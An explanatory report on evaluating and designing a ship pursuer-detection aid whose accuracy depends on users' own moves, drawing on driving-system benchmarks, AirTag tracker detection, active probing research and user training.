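| Aid's accuracy after 20 moves | Not measured | 75% | Not measured |
| Aid's accuracy when users stop | 95% | 75% | 87% |

In the hard trials, the extra moves raised the aid's accuracy from 60% to 75%. Sorting the trials by their final length would wrongly suggest that the aid gets worse with more moves, because it was right in 95% of the short trials and 75% of the long ones. The evaluator could fill in the missing cells by asking users, in a random selection of trials, to give a provisional answer after 10 moves and then continue to 20.

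### Recorded data and interactive tests in automated driving

Developers of automated driving have a similar measurement problem. They can test a system on recorded drives, where it plans the next few seconds while other cars repeat what they did in the recording, or let it drive in a simulator that responds to its actions. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) explains that a test on recordings scores the system in situations an expert driver got into, while an interactive test scores it in situations its own actions created.

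Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, compared eight systems' published scores on recorded-data and interactive tests. A recorded-data score that combines safety, progress and comfort predicted the interactive ranking well, with a rank correlation of 0.90 (identical rankings would give 1). But a system called SafeDrive ranked third on recorded data and fifth in the interactive test. The researchers attribute this to its caution, which avoids collisions in a four-second plan but leads to penalties for slow driving over a whole route. An older measure, the distance between the planned and recorded paths, had no reliable relationship with the interactive score. The comparison covers only eight systems, and a system's interactive score can vary by about five points out of 100 between runs.

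Larger reversals appear in an experiment by Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *When the Score Becomes the Target*. They took five driving systems that developers had optimised for a driving score and compared each with its earlier or simpler version. In one interactive test, the simulator placed the car exactly where the plan put it, then asked for a new plan every half second. In the other, a simulated controller steered a simplified car along the planned path. The table shows how optimisation changed each system's score, on a scale from 0 to 1:

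| System | Recorded data | Interactive, exact path | Interactive, with controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive-2B | +0.042 | −0.236 | +0.218 |
| ReCogDrive-8B | +0.035 | −0.200 | +0.158 |
| Qwen-Drive | +0.026 | −0.388 | +0.136 |
| NoRD | +0.108 | +0.156 | +0.186 |
| TOAD | +0.001 | +0.093 | +0.073 |

Qwen-Drive improved from 0.879 to 0.905 on recorded data but fell from 0.787 to 0.398 when the simulator followed its plans exactly. It left the road 111 times, up from 26. Its plans usually included slowing down, but each new plan tended to raise the speed again, which cannot be seen by testing one plan at a time. Among the optimised systems, NoRD scored lowest on recorded data but second highest in the exact-path test.

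The interactive tests used 288 scenes selected because an earlier system had failed in them, so harder scenes may explain some of the difference from the results on recorded data. Scene difficulty cannot explain the difference between the two interactive tests, which used the same scenes and began with identical plans. Zhu and colleagues conclude that a gain in score depends on how the simulator carries out the plans and feeds the results back to the system.

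An evaluator who tests a ship aid on recordings of unaided crews takes a similar risk. Once crews can see which ship the aid highlights, they may turn towards that ship or stop sooner, which changes the evidence the aid receives. An aid that does better on the recordings could therefore do worse at sea. The parallel is imperfect because a driving system controls the car, whereas an aid can only influence a person, who may ignore it.

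Recordings also mislead if the evaluator changes the user's course but not the other ships' courses. In the driving tests of *ReactSim-Bench* (2026), replayed traffic caused many collisions once the tested car departed from the recording, because the other cars could not react to it. A replayed pursuer would likewise keep responding to the user's original course and might look harmless, unless the evaluator recalculates its moves.

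Simulated users can also be unrealistic. When Bean and colleagues replaced their participants with language models, the simulated patients scored better than the real participants and poorly predicted their results. Chang and colleagues trained a simulated user on some of their real conversations, which raised the correlation with real users' accuracy on new questions by more than 20 points. An evaluator still needs some real users to check whether the simulated ones are realistic.

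### Mistakes that follow from a single aid-alone score

- **Blaming users for distrust.** If Crew A accepted every highlight, its score would rise by only 2 points, from 75% to 77%. A campaign to increase trust would achieve almost nothing.
- **Crediting the aid with its users' skill.** If one manufacturer tests its aid with captains who turn often and another uses beginners who sail straight, the first aid may look better even if both use the same rule.
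- **Finding a benefit of teamwork that isn't there.** A user who steers well can easily beat an aid-alone score from a simulation that always went straight. The fair comparison is with the aid's score on her own moves.
- **Blaming the software for a change in behaviour.** If a clearer display leads users to stop after 12 moves instead of 16, the aid's accuracy may fall although its rule is the same.
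- **Giving all users one accuracy figure.** An average of 87% could mean that the aid is right 97% of the time for half of the users and 77% for the other half. One group would then trust it too little and the other too much. With 16 trials per person, chance alone would give individual scores a standard deviation of about 8 points if the aid were equally accurate for everyone, but in this example it would be about 13. Anyone with the records of an existing study can make this check, provided that the users faced similar scenarios.

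## Designing the aid and training its users

Research on how people act under uncertainty suggests that many users won't learn better moves from experience, so letting them learn this way is only a partial remedy when their moves cause many of an aid's errors.

### Do people choose informative actions?

Kleinmuntz and Thomas (1987), in *The value of action and inference in dynamic decision making*, asked people to cure simulated patients with an unknown disease. People could focus on diagnosing the disease or try treatments and see what happened. The experimenters varied how risky the treatments were and whether a decision aid helped people interpret the results. Both affected performance, but most people did not adopt a strategy based on trying treatments, even when it would have worked better.

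José Kerstholt found the same preference when information had a price. In *The effect of information costs on strategy selection in dynamic tasks* (Kerstholt, 1996), people supervised a running athlete whose fitness sometimes fell, either for a real physical reason or because of a false alarm. They could buy information first or treat the runner straight away, which always earned more. People bought less information when it was expensive, but they still bought it when they should have acted. Kerstholt suggests that they had trouble weighing the cost of information against its diagnostic value and neglected the time it took.

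These results only partly apply to the ship task. Kerstholt's participants collected too much information, whereas the ship participants usually stopped with half their moves unused and half their answers wrong. This may be because a ship's officer can get information only by acting. In both cases, however, people seem poor at judging what one more observation is worth.

People also tend to choose tests that they expect their favourite explanation to pass. In a 1960 experiment, the psychologist Peter Wason told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule and asked them to discover it by proposing other triples. Many guessed a rule such as "numbers that increase by two" and proposed only triples that fitted it, such as 8, 10, 12. The real rule was any three numbers in increasing order, so these triples fitted it too and could not reveal the mistake. Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha argued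 in 1987 that this habit is often efficient, but that it fails when the true rule is broader than the guess.

If an officer goes right, sees a ship go right with her and keeps going right to see if it still follows, she is making Wason's mistake, because a patrol ship would pass this test too. Patton and colleagues report that wrong answers in the 2022 ship study were more often "shadowing" than "hunting". This result fits that account, since parallel courses would produce it, but so would a habit of answering "shadowing" when unsure.

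The closest experiments on detecting a pursuer while steering are by Gao and Scholl. In one version of their "wolf and sheep" displays, participants controlled an icon and had to avoid the wolf. Random disturbances in the wolf's path made it much harder to detect. A participant who flees is also testing which icon is the wolf, because the wolf follows her and the sheep do not. But she only needs to stay away from the wolf, so escaping well would not prove that she knows how to choose moves that reveal it.

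Some people move well without instruction. In the 2021 ship study, the more accurate participants mixed turns with straight runs. But designers shouldn't rely on users to do this. The six changes below either make the aid work better when users move poorly or help users move better. Patton and colleagues tested none of them on the ship aid.

### Score each ship against harmless behaviour

The counting aid measures only how well a ship's movements fit a pursuer. A better rule would compare how probable those movements are for a pursuer and for a harmless ship, and use the ratio of the two probabilities as its evidence.

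The invented tracks of the shadowing ship and the patrol ship show the difference. With the probabilities from the earlier two-ship example, each time the user goes up, the odds that a ship is shadowing her rise by a factor of 13 if it follows her and fall by the same factor if it goes right instead. The odds don't change while she is going right.

| User's course | Ship | Matches counted | Odds that the ship is shadowing, compared with the start |
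|---|---|---|---|
| Six moves right | Shadowing ship | 5 | Unchanged |
| Six moves right | Patrol ship | 5 | Unchanged |
| Three right, three up | Shadowing ship | 5 | 2,197 times higher |
| Three right, three up | Patrol ship | 3 | 169 times lower |

On the straight course, the counting aid has to pick a ship at random. An aid that used the ratio would have no evidence about either ship and could display "cannot tell". After the turn, it would have overwhelming evidence against the right one.

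This calculation assumes that the aid knows where a harmless ship would go. If it doesn't, it can average over the possibilities. If a harmless ship is equally likely to travel in any of the four directions, a shadowing ship is about 3.9 times as likely as a harmless one to keep pace with the user for two moves. With more moves in the same direction, this ratio approaches 4 but never passes it, because a quarter of harmless ships would have been going that way anyway.

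The weakness of this method is its model of harmless traffic. If a ferry and the user both turn at the same buoy, a model that predicts the ferry will go straight will treat every matching step after the turn as strong evidence of pursuit. The method therefore works better where harmless ships move predictably, such as in a shipping lane, than in a crowded harbour. Carlson and colleagues treat recognising intent as a classification task, which also requires examples of ordinary vessels that happen to move like hostile ones.

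An evaluator could test the new score on recorded trials before any user sees it, but must decide how to treat "cannot tell" answers. On the straight course, the counting aid picks the right ship half the time by luck, while the new aid never does because it answers "cannot tell". Accuracy alone would make the new aid look worse, so the evaluator should report hits, false alarms and undecided cases separately.

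### Wait until the moves have been informative

The ship aid shows its first highlight at the sixth move, whatever the first five were. A designer could instead delay the highlight until the user has made informative moves.

Simply demanding a clearer lead is not enough. Suppose that, in the two-ship illustration, the aid highlights a ship only if it leads by at least two matches after six moves:

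| User's moves | Matches that count | Hostile ship highlighted | Patrol ship highlighted | No highlight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six alongside the patrol ship | All | 12.7% | 12.7% | 74.6% |
| Six alongside the patrol ship | Only those on informative moves | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Three alongside, three in another direction | Only those on informative moves | 84% | 0.01% | 16% |

On the parallel course, requiring a lead of two makes highlights rarer, but half of them are still wrong. Counting only informative moves removes all highlights on that course. When the user turns, the aid almost never highlights the patrol ship, but it highlights nothing in about one trial in six.

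Phones that warn people about hidden trackers already depend on the user moving, because a phone lying on a desk cannot distinguish a planted tracker from one that a neighbour has lost. Apple's AirTag is a small tracker meant for finding lost keys, but stalkers have also hidden AirTags in people's belongings. In *AirGuard*, Heinrich, Bittner and Hollick (2022) reverse-engineered the detection software in iOS 15.2, the iPhone operating system released in December 2021. They found that, by default, the phone flagged a stranger's tracker as suspicious only after it had followed the user for at least 10 minutes and 840 metres.

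Distance is only a rough substitute for informative movement, though. If another passenger on the user's train is carrying a friend's keys with an AirTag attached, the tag can easily pass both thresholds. Like the officer beside the patrol ship, the user would have to change course, in this case by getting off, to find out whether the tag was following them. The software also considered whether the user was walking or in a vehicle. It contained a measure of how crowded the surroundings were, which would help on a train, but this measure did not seem to be active.

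Waiting for more evidence delays the warning. Heinrich and colleagues cite tests in which a warning took up to several hours to arrive, which may be too late for a person in danger. Waiting suits threats that develop slowly compared with the user's movements. Where a threat can do harm within a few moves, a graded display is safer, with a faint mark for weak evidence and a strong one for good evidence. Patton's later machine-learning aid used two colours for two levels of confidence, but the experiments did not compare it with a single colour, so the benefit of grading remains untested in the ship task. With either design, the display should show when the evidence is insufficient, because users may take a blank screen to mean that no ship is following.

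### Recommend the next move

An aid that can calculate which moves are informative can also suggest one. If ships 2 and 5 are keeping pace as the user moves right, the display might read: "Go up for three moves. A ship that is shadowing you will probably follow." The prediction matters as much as the instruction, because the user then knows what to watch for and can judge the result herself.

The best evidence that planned moves reveal intentions comes from automated cars. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State*, wanted a car to find out whether a nearby driver was paying attention. Their program works in a loop:

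1. It holds a probability that the driver is attentive.
2. For each plan it considers, it predicts how an attentive driver and a distracted driver would respond.
3. It prefers the plan whose expected responses would most reduce its uncertainty, balanced against the risk of a collision.
4. It carries out the start of the plan, observes the driver, updates the probability and plans again.

The car tested the other driver in ways a human driver would recognise, though the researchers had not programmed these particular tests. It edged into her lane, braked slightly in front of her, or crept forward at an intersection. Eight people then drove in a simulator, sometimes watching the road and sometimes playing a game on a phone. For both attentive and distracted drivers, the car's estimates were more accurate when it probed than when it only observed. However, the drivers were few and young, the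 simulator was simple, and the program had an explicit model of each kind of driver, which an aid at sea would rarely have.

Other studies have found similar results. *Guided Exploration of Human Intentions for Human-Robot Interaction* (2018) describes a robot car trying to change lanes in front of a human driver. If the car waits, the human keeps a steady speed and the car learns nothing about the driver. If it starts to move over, a cautious driver slows down and an aggressive one may accelerate. The car drove more efficiently with a policy that explored in this way than with one that did not. *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (2023) also found in simulation that active probing outperformed passive learning.

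In all these studies, a machine both chose the move and carried it out, so they don't show whether a person would follow such a recommendation or what she would learn from it. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025) tested another decision aid for ships, which advised students on how to avoid a collision. Students followed correct advice 82% of the time when it was to turn right, the direction favored under the collision rules they had learned, but only 61% of the time when it was to turn left. Users may similarly reject an informative move that looks improper, so the aid should offer the best move among those a competent officer would consider.

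Recommendations are most useful when users have time to act and several safe options. They also give users less practice in choosing moves themselves, which would matter if the aid failed.

### Make the move automatically

Automation removes the need to persuade the user. One example is the system that slows an airliner's climb before it reaches its cleared altitude. Of all the changes to the user's path, this one has the strongest evidence, though that evidence comes from simulation. However, the system prevents alarms that the crew's own climb would cause and does not have to reveal a pursuer, so an autopilot that steers a crewed ship to identify a threat would need its own test.

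A fixed automatic manoeuvre also lets an evaluator measure the aid under the strategy that will be used in service. But an opponent can learn the manoeuvre, and the crew may not know why the ship has turned. Automation therefore suits small, reversible changes that the crew would accept anyway, such as a slower climb. It is a poor choice for a detour that could endanger the ship.

The machine's actions can also make older evidence about people unreliable. Feng (2026), in *Human-Aware Agentic Driving*, considers cars that talk to their drivers, explain manoeuvres and prepare them to take control. Such a car helps produce the behaviour it uses to judge its driver's attention. Feng argues that whether earlier findings about attention still apply depends on how the car obtained its observations. If a driver looks up because the car has just spoken to her, her looking up is poor evidence of whether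 she was watching the road before.

### Show users how their moves affect the aid

An explanation of a recommendation tells the user why the aid picked a ship. A display of action-dependent reliability would tell her whether her moves have given the aid a fair chance to pick correctly. On a parallel course, these lead to quite different messages:

- **Explanation:** "Ship 2 has been shadowing your ship for 13 of the last 15 moves."
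- **Reliability display:** "Ship 2 would probably have made the same moves if it were harmless. Turn to find out."

The explanations in the ship study were of the first kind, and they made no measurable difference to accuracy. Nobody in the study saw the second kind, so we can infer little about it from that result.

The study by Pharmer and colleagues gives more evidence on explanations, and its results are mixed. In the first experiment, 72 students steered a ship through 40 encounters with one other vessel. An aid called Caskade advised them on which way to turn, and its advice was right in 28 of the 32 encounters that called for a turn. The students knew that Caskade considered safety, efficiency and the collision rules. They followed its turn advice 72% of the time, compared with 66% in an earlier study by the same group, in which the aid had not considered the rules.

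This is weak evidence for explaining the aid in advance. The comparison is between two separate studies, and the researchers had changed the aid's method as well as the instructions. The increase was supposed to come mainly from advice to turn left. The new figure for such advice was 61%, but the article gives the earlier figure as 48% in one place and 63% in another. The article also contradicts itself about safety, reporting that the first experiment's results support the prediction that ships would pass at safer distances than in the earlier study, but stating in its general discussion that they did not.

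The second experiment was a proper comparison. Half of 56 students saw Caskade's confidence beside each recommendation, and half did not. Those who saw it followed the turn advice 75% of the time, and the others 72%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Trust and safety did not differ significantly either. The numbers on the screen may be part of the reason:

| Difficulty of the encounter | Confidence shown | Advice that was correct | Advice that students followed, both groups |
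|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 75–80% | 100% | 81% |
| Medium | 70–74% | 73% | 73% |
| High | 65–69% | 59% | 64% |

Caskade's accuracy fell by 41 percentage points between the easiest and hardest encounters, but the confidence it displayed fell by at most 15 points. A student who believed the displayed confidence would have trusted the advice too little in the easiest encounters, where it was always right. Students in both groups had also noticed that the advice was worse in hard encounters, so they learned little from the display.

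More importantly for an action-dependent aid, the experimenters had decided in advance where Caskade would be wrong, so a student could respond to low confidence only by following the advice or rejecting it. An officer who learns from a reliability display that her course is uninformative has a more useful option, because she can change course and get better advice. We don't yet know whether people would use the display. An experimenter could test this directly and fairly easily by giving the display to half of the participants and comparing the aid's accuracy on the moves that each group made.

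The position of the message probably matters. In the ship study, the explanation was a line of text below the moving ships, and Patton and colleagues suspect that people stopped making the effort to read it. A designer could instead colour the arrow buttons the user clicks, for example grey for a direction that would reveal nothing about the leading suspect. This would take little of the user's attention. But marking every arrow for six suspects would soon make the screen confusing, so this option suits cases with one or two serious suspects.

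### Train users on the false alarms they caused

People can't correct a fault in their steering that they don't know about. In two of the ship study's three practice trials, the hostile ship had a different colour and the program announced how it would behave, so participants saw what real hunting and shadowing look like. The third introduced the aid. Nobody saw a harmless ship that looked hostile because of the participant's own course. Afterwards, participants learned only whether each answer was right.

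Someone who gets little feedback may correct the wrong thing. In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, Parakh and Feigh (2026) studied 26 people who commanded five aircraft in a naval game. Once a minute for up to seven minutes, one AI adviser recommended how many aircraft should defend the player's carrier, and another recommended how many should attack the enemy's. Players saw a running score but learned a game's final result only after a series of linked decisions.

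The timing of the defence affected the score most, and players did best when they sent defenders late and gradually, which was not what the defensive adviser recommended. After a bad game, however, players often kept their defence much the same and delayed their attack, which had less effect on the score. This moved them away from the attack adviser's usual advice, although the defensive adviser's advice was lowering their scores more. Parakh and Feigh conclude that players blamed the wrong decisions and the wrong AI agent.

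The researchers inferred blame indirectly, from what players changed, and have not yet analysed the questionnaires in which players said what they thought had gone wrong. A player might have delayed the attack out of caution, without blaming anyone. The researchers also took the best strategy to be the one that scored highest in the games, so a better one may exist.

Still, the experiment supports the worry that users who steer carelessly will blame the aid. A user who then trusts it less without changing her course will ignore some good warnings and keep causing bad ones. Parakh and Feigh recommend that interfaces show how much each decision contributed to the result.

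For the ship task, a trainer could do this with replays:

1. The trainee steers through a trial and names a ship.
2. If the aid highlighted a harmless ship, the program replays the trial and marks the moves on which that ship and a pursuer would have done the same thing.
3. The program then reruns the trial with a turn in the middle. The harmless ship keeps its course and the hostile ship responds to the turn.
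4. The trainee predicts which ship the aid will now highlight, and sees whether she was right.

The training examples should also include true alarms, and false alarms that happened by chance despite good steering. Otherwise, trainees may learn that every false alarm is their fault, or that most highlights are false. Training suits users who will work with the aid for months, and it still helps if the display fails. It takes time, both for the trainees and for whoever prepares the examples. People may forget the lesson under pressure, and no experiment has yet compared this kind of training with ordinary practice in the ship task.

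### What probing costs

A maneuver made at sea to gain information uses fuel and time, risks a collision, and may take the ship away from its escort. A long sideways run to expose a distant hunter also gives the hunter time to approach.

Whether a probe is worth its cost depends mainly on how likely a threat is. Suppose that a missed threat costs 100 units and a false accusation 10, and that a probe gives the right answer 95% of the time for hostile and harmless ships alike. Without a probe, the officer does whatever has the lower expected cost:

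| Chance that the ship is hostile | Best choice without a probe | Expected cost without a probe | Expected cost after a probe | Most she should pay for the probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Raise the alarm | 9.0 | 0.95 | About 8 |
| 1% | Do nothing | 1.0 | 0.55 | About 0.5 |

A detour that costs 2 units is worth taking in the first row but not in the second. An aid that recommends informative moves without considering their cost would send ships on many wasteful detours, because most suspects are harmless. Kerstholt's results suggest that users won't reliably correct for this themselves.

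Probing can also provoke the person being tested. Sadigh and colleagues warn that a defensive driver might become more aggressive when a car tests her, and they did not study whether people accept being tested. At sea, a sudden turn towards an unknown ship can look like an attack. It may also break the rules that Pharmer and colleagues taught their students, under which only one of two ships on a collision course should manoeuvre while the other holds its course and speed. If the ship that should hold its course turns to test the other's response, it causes the confusion the rule is meant to prevent.

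The most revealing probe may also be the most dangerous. When Sadigh's car edged towards a distracted driver, her failure to react showed that she was distracted, but it also meant that she might hit the car. The car moved back into its lane in such cases, but it had to start the manoeuvre before it had this evidence. *Multimodal Belief-Space Covariance Steering with Active Probing and Influence for Interactive Driving* (2026) describes a car that plans its probes within a limit on conditional value at risk, the average loss in the worst few per cent of outcomes. A ship aid needs a similar limit, and should never recommend a move whose safety depends on the suspect being harmless.

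That paper's example of a car merging into a lane shows another difficulty. The car's probing reveals how cooperative the other driver is, but it also encourages her to yield. If she yields, the car can merge, but this doesn't prove that she would have made room without the pressure. Likewise, a pursuer that breaks off because it notices it is being tested may look harmless for a while.

### An order of work for the designer

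1. Measure how much accuracy the users' moves cost. If the aid does almost as well on their moves as on those of a good reference strategy, work on how they use its advice instead.
2. Change the score so that it compares pursuit with harmless behaviour. This asks nothing of the user, and recorded trials are enough for a first check.
3. Run the new score silently to set the level of evidence at which a highlight appears. Include the cost of late warnings.
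4. Tell users when their course is uninformative. If they still don't turn, add a recommended move that is safe, lawful and worth its cost.
5. Train users with replays before they depend on the aid, and again after a few weeks of use.
6. Consider automatic moves only for small changes of path that remain safe if the aid is wrong.

The designer should measure accuracy again after each step, because any change to the display can change how people move.

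### Signs of trouble in service

Most of the warning signs are visible only if the program records the user's moves as well as its own highlights.

- **False alarms cluster on ships that were travelling parallel to the user.** The score or the threshold is giving weight to uninformative moves.
- **Users stop sooner than they did when the aid was new.** They may be treating the first highlight as the answer, and the aid will have less evidence to work with.
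- **Compliance falls after false alarms, but steering stays the same.** Users are blaming the aid for errors that they could prevent.
- **The aid is much more accurate for some crews than for others in similar traffic.** The less successful crews probably need training more than they need a new device.
- **"Cannot tell" becomes more common.** Traffic may have changed, users may have stopped making informative moves, or opponents may have learned to hide their responses.
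- **Users reject most recommended moves.** The recommendations may be too costly or look unsafe, and the users may be right.
- **Other vessels change course or complain when the ship probes.** The probes are altering the behaviour they are supposed to reveal, and the designer should make them gentler or rarer.
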